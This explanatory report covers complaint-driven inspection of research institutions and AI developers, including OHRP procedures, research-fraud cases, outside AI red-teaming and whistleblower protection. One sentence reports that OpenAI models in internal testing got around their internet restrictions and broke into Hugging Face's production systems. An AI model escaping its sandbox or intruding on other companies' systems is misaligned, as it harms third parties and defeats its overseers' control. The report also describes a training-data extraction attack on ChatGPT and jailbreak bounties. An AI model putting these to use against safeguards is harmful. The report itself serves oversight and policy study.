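# External Complaints and Third-Party Inspection of Research Institutions and AI Developers

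## How a complaint can lead to an inspection

In a complaint-driven inspection, an authority examines an institution because somebody has reported a problem there. Regulators use these inspections for clinical trials, animal laboratories, workplaces and chemical plants, and lawmakers in the European Union and some US states are now building versions for AI developers. The process has five steps: complaint, screening, verification, inspection and enforcement. Authorities sometimes merge two steps or skip one, and a case can end at any step.

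A complaint is a report to an institution or an authority that a named body has broken a rule or created a danger. Some complainants are outsiders, such as rival scientists, campaign groups, customers or victims. Others are whistleblowers, who are current or former employees or contractors reporting wrongdoing or danger at the institution. Whistleblowers tend to know more than outsiders and to risk more, since an employer can dismiss them. Dismissal is one form of retaliation, which means punishing someone for reporting. Another is a lawsuit, which an institution can also bring against an outsider.

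### The five steps

The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) oversees experiments on people that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) conducts or funds. It is a convenient example because it publishes both its procedure and its caseload.

The first step is a written complaint. Many cases probably end before this point, though nobody can count them, because the person who saw the problem did not recognise it, did not know where to write or feared retaliation. OHRP tries to reduce that fear by accepting anonymous complaints and, on request, withholding a complainant's name from the institution, according to *OHRP's Compliance Oversight Assessments*, the procedures HHS published in January 2024. Complaints come from research subjects, their relatives, study coordinators and investigators. The office also learns of problems from published papers and from institutions,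 which must report their own serious incidents. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026, it received 47 complaints and 183 incident reports, 37 of which were follow-ups to earlier reports, according to OHRP's *DCO Activity Data*.

The authority's staff first screen a complaint to decide whether it is specific, credible and within the authority's powers. They then open a case, refer the matter elsewhere or drop it. OHRP staff ask whether the office has jurisdiction, which usually depends on whether the study involves HHS money or HHS scientists. They also ask whether the complaint is "substantiated", which here means that the office has enough evidence to say that the conduct described would break the rules. The complainant does not have to prove the violation.

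Many complaints fall outside the office's jurisdiction. Its charts show 433 complaints over the last three quarters of fiscal 2021, of which 300, or 69%, did not concern human-subjects research. The office has since stopped counting those, so its recent totals cover only complaints about human-subjects research. Even so, it had only three active cases in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, when it received 47 complaints, compared with ten active cases and 25 complaints a year earlier. These figures don't show what share of complaints lead to a case, because an active case may have begun years before.

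Public Citizen, a US campaign group, noticed a similar decline earlier. It cited a July 2017 report by the department's inspector general that documented a steep fall in the formal evaluations OHRP opened after allegations. Public Citizen concluded that the office was routinely bypassing its own procedures, but the decline alone does not establish that. The current procedures allow staff to settle a minor matter by writing to the institution, or to work through a concern about an ongoing trial with its sponsor, without opening an investigation, and some of the missing cases may have been handled this way. The office generally issues no determination letter when it settles a minor matter informally, so an outsider cannot tell a complaint that staff resolved quietly from one that they ignored. The HHS Office of Inspector General raised the same problem, warning that incomplete public reporting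 may give an appearance of limited oversight.

Verification means that experts independent of both the complainant and the institution check a complaint's factual claims. OHRP's practice only partly fits that definition. The office first sends the institution a letter that describes the allegation and asks it to investigate itself, send its records by a set date and, if it finds a violation, propose a plan to correct it. Staff then study the reply and send further questions until they can decide. They may interview people, and they bring in outside experts "as needed". If the institution's answer satisfies them, the case ends. This process saves the office work, and the institution holds the records, but it also means that the accused institution assembles most of the case file.

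Authorities open for-cause inspections in response to a particular complaint, incident or suspicion, and make routine inspections on a schedule, at random or by risk score. OHRP calls its for-cause work "investigations" and its routine work "evaluations", and it can complete either by reading documents remotely. In Relias Media's *No need to panic when OHRP comes a calling*, an OHRP official explained that staff look for evidence of systemic problems when deciding whether to make a for-cause visit. A complaint that is true and serious for the people in one study may therefore not lead to a visit.

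When choosing institutions for routine evaluations, the office considers factors including how much HHS research an institution does, where it is, and whether another regulator has audited it recently. The activity page also lists a history of reporting relatively few incidents as a criterion. An institution that never reports anything may be safe, or it may have stopped looking for problems, and only a visit that nobody requested can show which. Routine evaluations have become rare. They made up seven of the office's 14 active cases in the third quarter of fiscal 2021 and none of its three active cases in early fiscal 2026.

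Enforcement is the step at which the authority orders a correction or imposes a penalty. OHRP can require corrective actions, and it can restrict or attach conditions to the institution's assurance, the written promise to follow the rules that every institution must give before it does HHS-funded research on people. If subjects may be in danger, OHRP can demand an immediate suspension of the research before it finishes investigating, though it describes such cases as rare. Most possible outcomes are milder: the office finds no violation, finds one and accepts the institution's plan, or makes recommendations that the institution may decline. Either side can ask the director to reconsider. The inspector general counted one changed finding in 492 evaluations since 2000, so reversals seem to be very unusual. The inspector general read that record as consistent with OHRP's independence from the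 institutions and the rest of the department, but it does not show whether the findings were right.

### Why authorities wait for complaints

Few authorities try to inspect everyone instead of relying on complaints, though in principle they could. The usual explanation comes from a study of the US Congress. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) contrasts two ways legislators can oversee government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators search for problems themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies, observing agencies in the field and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up rules that let citizens and interest groups monitor the agencies, and they respond when somebody raises an alarm.

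Magazinnik (2020), in lecture slides for the MIT course *Introduction to the American Political Process*, sets out the assumptions behind the argument. Congress can use both methods, agencies act as its agents, and its members want to be re-elected, so they seek credit and avoid blame. A patrol takes a lot of resources, and much of what it finds will concern matters that no voter cares about. An alarm takes almost none of the legislator's resources, because the interest group has paid for the monitoring, and a constituent will be grateful for the help. Legislators will therefore prefer alarms. McCubbins and Schwartz also concluded, more surprisingly, that a Congress that holds few hearings may still be overseeing agencies well. Cameron and Gordon (2021) note in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, a draft chapter that reviews the later theory, that officials who expect an alarm may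 also behave better in advance.

Not all of this applies to research oversight, since inspectors do not stand for re-election. The argument from cost applies even more strongly, because a small inspectorate cannot routinely inspect thousands of laboratories but can answer a few dozen complaints. Complaints also direct its limited visits to places where someone has already seen a possible problem.

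The argument holds, however, only if someone who can complain can also see the harm. Fabricated data is visible, if at all, only to a colleague or a very careful reader, and a laboratory animal cannot file a complaint about its own treatment. Better design can solve part of this problem. A fire-alarm system, in Magazinnik's summary, includes laws that give people access to information, let them challenge decisions in court and help them organise. If a legislature invites complaints but leaves the relevant facts secret, hardly anyone will be able to use the system.

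Cameron and Gordon collect several further difficulties that later theorists found. They call the person who raises the alarm a sentinel, and the usefulness of the alarms depends heavily on what the sentinel wants. Students, for example, complain about unfairly low grades but not unfairly high ones. Similarly, in a model that the economist Canice Prendergast published in 2003, a client complains when an official wrongly refuses a benefit but never when the official wrongly grants it, so the overseer hears about only one kind of error. Customers of an AI company may have a similar bias, complaining about refusals but not about dangerous answers that they wanted. Deborah Beim, Alexander Hirsch and Jonathan Kastellec modelled judges who dissent to alert a higher court and found the opposite problem, in which a sentinel with extreme views raises so many alarms that the court begins to ignore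 them. Complaint screeners face much the same problem when one campaign group sends in hundreds of complaints.

Cameron and Gordon's own model concerns challengers who accuse a sitting politician before the voters. They find that such accusations can be very informative if voters can check them with almost no effort. Where checking is hard, the accused can dismiss the accusation as fake, and voters often disregard it. These results come from formal models rather than measurements, and they concern voters rather than inspectors, but they give a good reason for the verification step. Complaints about research are seldom easy to check, and an authority without its own experts has little basis for challenging a confident denial.

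Someone must also act on the complaint. Hall and Miler (2008) accepted that aggrieved interests will reliably complain to Congress, but pointed out that political scientists knew far less about whether individual legislators then step in. McCubbins himself moved to a more conditional position in *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994), which criticised earlier scholars for assuming either that oversight works or that it fails, and set out to derive the conditions for each. Handing power to expert agencies improves government under some of these conditions but amounts to giving the power away under others. The same question arises for any inspectorate that understands a technology less well than the organisations it inspects.

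### Who oversees research

Several kinds of authority run some version of the five steps.

- Research funders have integrity offices for cases of research misconduct, which US federal rules define as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.
- Human-subject regulators such as OHRP protect the people on whom scientists experiment.
- Animal-welfare regulators inspect the places where scientists keep and use animals.
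- Workplace-safety inspectors deal with dangers to the staff, in a laboratory as in any other workplace.
- Arms-control bodies, such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, check whether states are keeping a treaty, and there the complainant is normally another state.

Each of these bodies protects different people, so each relies on different people to notice a problem. A trial participant can describe what a doctor told her, but fabrication is usually exposed by a co-worker or another scientist in the same field.

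### AI developers as research institutions

Product regulation that waits for customers to complain would miss some of the dangers of AI, because an AI company is a laboratory as well as a seller of products. It trains models whose abilities it does not fully know in advance, tests them for dangerous skills, and uses them in its own research before anyone outside has seen them. These models can harm outside companies without a product launch. In 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing got around their restrictions on internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

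*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses "internal AI use" to mean a developer's use of AI models in its own research, development and operations. The paper argues that the risks depend on things an outsider cannot observe, such as how well the company monitors its AI agents and what it permits them to do. Independent testers have mostly examined models through an external interface before release, so they have learned little about either. The concern is greatest at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, although each law sets its own threshold for which companies qualify. The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

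The condition behind the fire-alarm argument is therefore less likely to hold where an AI developer most resembles a laboratory. A company notices intruders on its own servers, but if a monitoring system fails and the agent it was watching happens to do no damage, only the developer's staff are likely to know. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, found "systemic opacity in key areas" across the industry. It recommended legal protection for whistleblowers and independent evaluators, and a system for reporting harms that appear after release. These measures would let more people see problems and make it safer to report them, but they would not oblige any authority to respond.

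*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists four channels for raising concerns under the EU's AI Act. Citizens can complain to national market surveillance authorities. Downstream providers, the companies that build products on somebody else's model, can complain to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. A scientific panel can also send the AI Office a qualified alert, a formal and reasoned warning about a model. An existing EU directive protects whistleblowers, the only one of these groups certain to have worked inside the developer.

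The alternative to waiting for a complaint is to place inspectors inside the organization. Charnock and colleagues propose continuous embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Nuclear regulators and bank supervisors already send people on site in a similar way. An embedded evaluator can find a fault that no customer or victim has noticed, but under the present voluntary arrangements the company decides whether to let the evaluator in.

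## Complaints from outside the institution

Outsiders cannot open a laboratory's notebooks or question its staff, so their complaints usually have to be based on what the institution has released. Most outsiders who complain about research rely on published papers, though animal-welfare groups sometimes send undercover investigators into laboratories. Outsiders who test AI models mostly use ordinary customer accounts.

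### Evidence in published research

Journalists call people who search other scientists' papers for errors and fraud "research sleuths". Much of their work concerns images, because biology papers print pictures of experiments as evidence. In a western blot, for example, a researcher separates the proteins in a sample and records them as dark bands. Two different samples will not produce bands with the same edges, specks and background noise, so an exact match means somebody has used one image twice. A plain copy may be a filing mistake, but a rotated, mirrored or stretched copy is harder to explain that way. Programs such as Imagetwin now search for matches automatically, but a person still has to judge them.

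For *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (2016), Elisabeth Bik, Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang checked 20,621 papers from 40 journals by eye. They found problematic figures in 3.8% of the papers and judged that at least half of these had features suggesting deliberate manipulation, though a duplicated image does not show who duplicated it or why.

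A paper's numbers can also reveal an error. If 20 people each answer a question with a whole number, their average must be a multiple of 1/20, or 0.05. A paper that reports an average of 3.47 for that group contains an error, perhaps in the average or in the number of people. *The GRIM Test*, by Nicholas Brown and James Heathers (2016), turned this observation into a general check that the average multiplied by the number of people is a whole number, allowing for rounding. The check works only on small samples because, with 100 or more people, every average with two decimal places is possible.

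Sleuths can check a study more closely when its authors share their raw data. Data Colada, a blog by the behavioural scientists Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joe Simmons, examined an Excel file from a study co-authored by Francesca Gino, then a professor at Harvard Business School. Excel files store the order in which the program calculates its formulas, and this order can preserve traces of where a row used to be. The bloggers concluded in 2023 that someone had moved rows between experimental groups in a way that supported the study's hypothesis. Gino denies falsifying data.

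All these methods favour the detection of careless work. Someone who invents fresh, plausible numbers for every experiment leaves no duplicate to find.

### From a public comment to a complaint

Many sleuths post their findings first on PubPeer, a website where anyone can comment on a published paper, anonymously if they wish. A typical comment reproduces the figure and marks the areas that match. Other specialists can then check the claim, and the paper's authors can reply, before anyone makes a formal accusation.

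PubPeer comments differ from complaints because no one is obliged to respond to them. In *The British lawyer using US courts to fight research fraud* (Grove, 2026), Eugenie Reich, a science journalist who became a lawyer for whistleblowers, says that institutions reacted quickly to online allegations around 2005, when electronic journals first let readers compare articles easily. By about 2011, she says, there were so many allegations that institutions felt able to ignore them. Reich has an interest in this account because she represents complainants, but it would help explain why comments on some papers go unanswered for years.

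A complainant who wants a decision writes to a journal, a university or a funder. A journal's editors can ask the authors for the original images and can correct or retract the paper, but they cannot search a laboratory. The usual next step is the university's misconduct procedure. The university has the records and authority over the researcher, but its reputation and grants are at stake. A US funder can press for an inquiry but normally leaves the first one to the university. A complaint is easier to act on if it identifies the exact figures, the matching areas and the grant that paid for the work.

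### The Dana-Farber case

Sholto David, a molecular biologist in Wales, had never worked at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, a Harvard-affiliated hospital and research centre in Boston. In late 2023, while writing about a researcher at another cancer centre, he followed co-authors from paper to paper and came to Dana-Farber's research, according to Retraction Watch's *Dana-Farber settles suit alleging image manipulation for $15 million* (2025).

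He published his findings in January 2024 on the blog For Better Science, under the title *Dana-Farberications at Harvard University*. The post reproduced western blot bands that seemed to appear twice, duplicated plots of cell measurements, and photographs of mice that seemed to be reused for different treatments and dates. Some of this was already on PubPeer, where David counted 18 entries about problematic images for one senior executive alone. The post is mocking and often assumes bad intent, which the images cannot establish by themselves.

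David also contacted Dana-Farber Cancer Institute and Harvard Medical School. Dana-Farber then sought to retract six studies and correct 31 others, according to the WSJ's *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute to Pay $15 Million to Settle Fraud Allegations*. Its president was an author of some of the affected papers, so the institute was examining the work of its own leaders.

An outsider's part in a case often ends with the corrections, but here Reich told David that he could sue under the False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the US government. David filed the suit in April 2024. His complaint listed 95 studies and named grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that had relied on data in some of them. Reich told Retraction Watch that most of the evidence had been public for a long time, and that David's contribution was to put it together "in a way that makes sense for enforcement".

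The settlement came 20 months later, on 16 December 2025. Dana-Farber agreed to pay $15 million, and David's share was $2,625,000, or 17.5%, according to the Department of Justice's *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute Agrees to Pay $15M to Settle Fraud Allegations*. He has to share that money with his legal team. Dana-Farber made several admissions:

- Its researchers used six NIH grants for work that led to 14 publications with misrepresented or duplicated images and data.
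- A supervising researcher did not oversee them sufficiently, and the institute spent money from those grants on costs that the rules did not allow.
- Another researcher received four NIH grants after submitting applications that discussed a journal article without disclosing that some of its images and data were misrepresented or duplicated.

These admissions cover 15 papers, far fewer than the complaint listed, but a settlement records what both sides will accept and does not rule on each paper. The Department of Justice also said that liability had not been determined. Reich herself described the supervisor's failing as allowing a pattern of flawed data, rather than fraud.

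Dana-Farber paid less because it cooperated with investigators. The institute summarised documents for them, handed over material without a subpoena and disclosed further allegations that the government could use. More than $8.5 million of the payment counted as restitution, so the government settled for less than twice its claimed losses, according to WilmerHale's *Recent False Claims Act Settlement Highlights the Importance of Vetting Federal Grant* (2025). The False Claims Act allows the government to recover three times its losses.

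### What the False Claims Act asks of an outsider

The False Claims Act prohibits knowingly making a false claim for federal money, or causing one to be made, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Fabricating an experiment does not by itself violate the Act. The government alleged that Dana-Farber had falsely certified compliance with its grant terms, spent grant money on costs the rules excluded, and won grants with misleading statements.

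The Act lets a private person, called a relator, sue in the government's name. The U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance* sets out the procedure. The relator files a complaint and gives the government substantially all the material evidence. The complaint stays secret for at least 60 days while the government investigates, and a judge can extend that period, as one did in David's case. The government then either takes over the suit or leaves the relator to pursue it alone.

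If the government takes over the suit, the relator normally receives between 15% and 25% of the money recovered. A relator who wins without the government receives between 25% and 30%. In either case, the defendant must also pay the relator's reasonable legal costs. But after a hearing, the government can dismiss or settle the suit over the relator's objections, and a relator who brings a clearly frivolous case alone may have to pay the defendant's lawyers.

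The False Claims Act gives a complainant more power than most complaint systems do. The Attorney General has a duty to investigate violations, and a relator, the private person who sues on the government's behalf, can usually continue the case if the government declines to join. At the Office for Human Research Protections, by contrast, a complaint ends if staff decline to open a case.

The public disclosure bar can block an outsider's suit. A court must dismiss the suit if "substantially the same" allegations or transactions have already appeared in the news media, in a federal report or investigation, or in a federal proceeding involving the government. The suit can continue if the government opposes dismissal or the relator qualifies as an "original source". An original source either gave the government the information before it became public, or has independent knowledge that materially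 adds to what is public and gave it to the government before suing.

Courts have applied the bar strictly. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States ex rel. O'Connor v. USCC Wireless Investment, Inc.* (2025), two relators accused a mobile-phone company of using sham small businesses to obtain nearly $165 million in discounts at government auctions. They brought an engineering study, interviews with employees and a contract that an earlier lawsuit had not mentioned. The court still upheld the dismissal because the earlier suit had described the same basic scheme. The D.C. Circuit asks whether public information already gave the government enough to investigate, which it does if both the misrepresentation and the truth are public, even if nobody has yet called the combination a fraud.

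That test could hurt a sleuth's case, since a duplicated image and its false label may appear on the same page. The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Silbersher v. Valeant Pharmaceuticals Int'l* (2024) was more favourable to an outsider who worked from public documents. The relator, a patent lawyer, accused a drug company of deceiving the patent office. According to the legal newsletter IP Update, the court found that the scattered documents, even taken together, did not disclose enough facts for a reader to infer fraud, so the bar did not apply.

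The case settled before a court had to rule on David's evidence, and lawyers could dispute whether a journal article or a PubPeer thread counts as "news media". His 17.5% share is above the 10% limit that the U.S. Code sets for suits based mainly on other people's disclosures in the media or official proceedings, so the parties evidently did not treat his suit as one of those. The government's support is especially valuable to an outsider who relies on public documents, because it can let the suit proceed even when the bar would otherwise apply.

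The Act also protects employees, contractors and agents against retaliation, but not outsiders. The best-known earlier research case came from an insider. Joseph Thomas, a former laboratory technician at Duke University, received $33.8 million from a $112.5 million settlement. WilmerHale expects David's payment to encourage more suits by people outside the institution. Reich told Grove that six to twelve lawyers are now interested in this work, compared with perhaps one besides herself in 2023.

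A district court in Florida held that private suits of this kind violate the Appointments Clause, the constitutional rule on how the government appoints its officers. An appeals court reversed that decision on 1 September 2026 but sent the defendants' other constitutional arguments back to the lower court. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* lists further challenges pending in two other appeals courts.

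In other countries, an outsider may have no comparable route. Reich said the UK Research Integrity Office has no legal power to intervene in an institution's investigation. Even in the United States, the Act covers only false claims for federal money. It could apply to an AI company that lied to win a government contract, but not to a company only because its model is dangerous.

### The risk of being sued

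Gino's lawsuit is the clearest recent example of outsiders being sued for publishing an accusation. Data Colada took its concerns to Harvard before publishing them. Harvard Business School investigated, concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct and removed her from teaching and research. In August 2023 she sued Harvard and the three bloggers for $25 million, claiming they had defamed her and conspired to damage her reputation. She also claimed that Harvard had written a new misconduct policy just for her, had broken its contract with her, and would have treated a man differently.

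Judge Myong Joun dismissed the defamation claims in September 2024. He ruled that Gino was a public figure, so the First Amendment strongly protected people who scrutinised her work. The conspiracy claim also failed because it depended on the defamation claims and Gino had not plausibly alleged any agreement between Harvard and the bloggers (Poets&Quants, *Judge Dismisses Francesca Gino’s Defamation Claims Against Harvard, Data Colada*, 2024). Joun also dismissed her claims that Harvard had violated her privacy and interfered with her publishers (The Harvard Crimson, 2024), but he let the contract claim proceed.

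Harvard later revoked Gino's tenure. *Francesca Gino Tells Court Harvard 'Tries To Completely Sidestep' The Central Question* (Ethier, 2026) reports her argument that Harvard had never proved "grave misconduct" and that a jury should decide the matter. *Federal Judge Sides With Harvard, Ends Francesca Gino's Tenure Lawsuit* (Chen, 2026) reports that a federal judge ruled for Harvard on 2 November 2026, finding that no reasonable jury could conclude that the university had acted dishonestly, without a reasonable basis or against its own procedures. The ruling concerned how Harvard had treated Gino, so it is not an independent finding that she falsified data.

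The bloggers won, but it took more than a year and they needed lawyers from the start. Supporters raised over $300,000 to help pay for their defence. A sleuth without well-known supporters might have withdrawn the posts. US law generally protects opinions based on accurate, disclosed facts, which gives complainants a reason to publish their evidence along with their conclusions. The protection is weaker when the accused is a private figure, as most junior researchers are.

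### Testing AI models from outside

Outsiders can experiment on a released AI model, which they cannot do with a published paper. For *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped and sometimes produced passages from its training data, including people's contact details. The researchers extracted more than 10,000 distinct memorised examples with about $200 of queries. They told OpenAI what they had found and waited 90 days before publishing.

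Their method also shows why such work is legally awkward. Testers often have to bypass safeguards or generate certain kinds of content, which AI companies' terms of service commonly prohibit. Automated misuse detection may not distinguish researchers from attackers, and the company can close either's account. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he published evidence that its image generator could reproduce frames from well-known films.

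Hacking law adds to the uncertainty. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation, and a company might argue that a tester who broke its terms had no authorisation. In 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and it may not cover someone who tests for biased or dangerous answers instead of security flaws. Researchers also asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the law against bypassing digital locks. The office refused in 2024, largely because it thought their difficulties came from companies' terms and account bans, which an exemption would not change.

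*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, proposed that the companies remove these obstacles voluntarily. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows its rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend researchers' accounts. The second promise is harder to keep, because the company has to know who is a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting independent bodies such as universities vouch for people in advance, or giving suspended researchers an appeal with a proper explanation.

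The legal promise would not much help criminals who pretend to be researchers, since it covers only people who follow the disclosure rules, and a company can still take action against anyone who causes harm. A more serious problem is who decides what counts as good faith. If the company decides, a researcher with embarrassing findings cannot rely on the promise. The role for universities is meant to address this, although it could leave out journalists, artists and others without institutional backing.

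Protection from lawsuits does not ensure that anyone reads a tester's report. To address this problem, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) borrows from software security and proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, with details such as the system and version affected, how to reproduce the flaw and which policy it breaches. These details matter more in a complaint about a model than in one about a paper, because a model may answer the same question differently each time and its developer can replace it at any time. Anyone can still check a western blot published in a journal, but a tester who did not record a model's version may be unable to demonstrate the flaw a month later.

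The 2025 paper also recommends that companies accept reports about a wide range of flaws, with legal protection for the people who send them, and that a shared system pass each report to every company affected. A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others, so if only the first company receives the report, its competitors' customers remain exposed.

Companies have adopted parts of this, mostly through bounties for particular flaws. Anthropic opened an invitation-only programme in August 2024 that paid up to $15,000 for methods of defeating its safeguards across many topics. In July 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first tester who could defeat the biological safeguards of ChatGPT agent with a single prompt, but it selected the testers and required them to sign a confidentiality agreement. Google launched a bounty programme for AI flaws in October 2025. It excludes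 prompts that merely make a model produce forbidden content, and asks users to report those through the product. These programmes pay people to find faults and give them someone to write to. But testers bound by confidentiality cannot publish their findings if the company does nothing, so they cannot apply the public pressure that made David's post effective.

### Using incident reports to direct audits

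Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Peggy Xu and colleagues (2022) wanted to connect outsiders' reports to a formal examination of the company. In *Outsider Oversight*, they compared auditing in finance, health, environmental protection and other fields. They concluded that requiring AI companies to undergo audits would achieve little unless somebody also designed the institutions around those audits. Two of their proposals directly concern complaints.

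One proposal is a national system for reporting incidents involving AI. Auditors cannot examine every system, and the reports would help them choose which to examine and what to look for. Ten similar reports about one product might justify an audit that a single report would not. Another proposal is a board to certify auditors, set standards for their work and discipline them. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals to supervise the auditors of listed companies. Certification could also make companies more willing to grant access, because auditors would lose their licence for leaking company secrets.

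A company cannot carry out this plan alone. It can publish a reporting form or hire an auditor, but only a public authority can give an auditor the right to enter a company without its consent. The reporting system would still miss harms that victims do not notice. For example, a job applicant rejected by software may never learn that software was involved.

Lack of access is the larger limit on outside complaints about frontier AI. A safe harbour protects research only on models that the public can use, so outsiders still cannot examine unreleased models or a developer's internal use of AI. Businesses that build on a model may know its faults better than ordinary users, but they too see only the version the developer sells. Campaign groups that complain about an AI company often have to compare its published safety promises with its published test results. This can reveal a missing report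 or a broken promise, but an outsider is unlikely to detect a false statement about internal testing unless someone inside the company provides the records.

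## Whistleblowing by staff

Employees and contractors can often supply the internal records that outsiders lack, though they risk retaliation if they do. They can report a concern to their employer or a public authority, or make it public, usually through a journalist.

### Where staff can report

An internal report goes to a manager, a compliance office or a company hotline. This is potentially the fastest route, because a manager already understands the work and, if they agree with the report, can stop an experiment the same day. It is also the hardest route to use anonymously, because even an unsigned report about a particular test may point to the few people who ran it. The person handling the report may also work for the executive it accuses.

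A public authority, such as a regulator or an attorney general, can withhold the whistleblower's name from the employer. It may also have the power to demand records and impose penalties, and laws against retaliation usually cover reports made to it. But its staff have to screen the complaint and learn how the institution works, so an investigation can take months or years.

A journalist can publish within days, and publicity sometimes prompts a company to act after it has ignored its own staff. Journalists often promise to protect their sources, but an employer may still work out who spoke to them. Staff who go to the press usually have less legal protection than those who go to an authority, and many have signed confidentiality agreements. They must also be careful what they reveal, because an article that explains how to defeat a model's safeguards could help people misuse it.

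### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

There is little systematic evidence about how people choose between these routes or what happens to them afterwards. Beri and Baker (2026) tried to collect some in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. They drew 30 names at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. They spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, mostly reading interviews and news reports. When they could not establish whether some cases had a particular feature, they gave a range, with the lower figure counting none of the unclear cases and the higher figure counting all of them.

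Half the whistleblowers made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last report outside it. Many people apparently try their employer first and go elsewhere when that fails. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. In 80% of cases the wrongdoing was ongoing rather than a single event, and where the researchers could date its end, it typically lasted about three years. An inspector who arrived some months after a report would therefore often still have had wrongdoing to find.

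Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The most common forms were harassment (27–37%) and unjust dismissal (20–30%). At least four people received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of 43–57% of the whistleblowers, though it helped the careers of 17–30%.

At least 43% of those who reported had feared retaliation, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act. Because these figures cover only people who reported, the fears and doubts may have been stronger among colleagues who kept quiet. An authority cannot easily prevent retaliation, but it can address the doubt by answering complaints and explaining what it did with them.

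Only four of the 30 whistleblowers, or 13%, sought anonymity, and two of the four later lost it. The figure is probably low because Beri and Baker drew their cases from lists of notable whistleblowers, and anonymous ones seldom become famous. Beri and Baker also suggest that many whistleblowers were too distressed to plan carefully.

A more serious bias, which Beri and Baker acknowledge, is that the sample contains only people whose reports attracted attention. It leaves out people who stayed silent and people whose complaints went unnoticed, so it cannot show why some reports succeed and others fail. This bias could raise the retaliation figure, because reporters like stories about punished whistleblowers, or lower it, because an employer that silenced someone early would have left no famous case to count. Even an unbiased random sample of 30 would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage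 points either way. The study is good evidence that retaliation against well-known whistleblowers is common, but it does not give a reliable rate for all whistleblowers.

### Paying for reports

Paying whistleblowers can make the risk more acceptable. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays them between 10% and 30% of the money it collects as a result of their information, provided the case produces more than $1 million in sanctions. A tip that led to a $20 million penalty would earn between $2 million and $6 million, but only after the SEC had won or settled the case and collected the money. Complainants can also receive a share of the money recovered through a False Claims Act suit, as in the Dana-Farber case.

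The SEC programme brought in more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023, according to Beri and Baker. In fiscal 2024, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people. These figures do not give a success rate, because awards usually come years after the tip and not every useful tip qualifies for one. The volume of tips suggests that a reward programme may need a lot of screening. Critics put the programme's staff at 30 to 50 people, which would mean roughly 500 to 830 tips per person each year.

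Rewards could encourage false accusations, but Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how many of them succeed. If innocent companies often had to pay fines, they would have less reason to obey the law, since they might be punished either way. A false tip that the authority rejects does not have that effect, though it still takes time to review.

Money might also displace moral motives. At least 87% of the whistleblowers in the sample seemed to act partly from conscience, and at least a third also seemed to bear a grudge. Experiments conflict on whether rewards displace moral motives, but a review that Beri and Baker cite found that, overall, rewards make people more likely to report. Beri and Baker's own cases cannot settle the question, because only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them.

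A whistleblower's reward should not exceed the penalty. Otherwise an employee and an employer could agree to break the law, report it, pay the penalty and divide the profit. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, offers whistleblowers no reward. Its highest penalty is $1 million per violation, so even a reward of 30% would be at most $300,000 per violation, and an experienced AI researcher may have several times that amount in company shares. AI staff can use the SEC programme only if the wrongdoing breaks securities law, for example because the company misled investors about its technology.

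### How an inspection can expose a whistleblower

An authority can keep a whistleblower's name secret and still reveal who they are. If it inspects companies only after somebody reports them, a company knows when inspectors arrive that someone has talked. If only three people knew about the problem, the company has only those three to suspect.

The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel analysed this problem in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019). Their model has an authority, a possible wrongdoer and a monitor who knows what the wrongdoer is doing. The wrongdoer cannot see whether the monitor has reported, but can see whether the authority intervenes. An employer in that position can therefore threaten in advance to punish an employee if inspectors come.

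If the authority inspects only after a report, this threat is very effective. The employee stays silent, so no inspectors come and the employer never has to carry out the threat. The authority receives no complaints and may conclude that the company is behaving well.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel propose making an inspection a less reliable sign to the employer that someone has reported. The authority must sometimes inspect when it has received no report, and it may also have to leave some reports uninspected.

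Some invented numbers show how this works. Imagine 1,000 companies, each with one employee who could report a dangerous practice, and suppose that 10% of these employees do so. The authority inspects 60% of the time after a report and 20% of the time without one. The 100 reports lead to 60 inspections, and the 900 companies without a report receive 180. In total there are 240 inspections, of which 60 followed a report. An employer who sees an inspector can therefore infer only a 25% chance that the employee reported:

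0.06 / (0.06 + 0.18) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 25%

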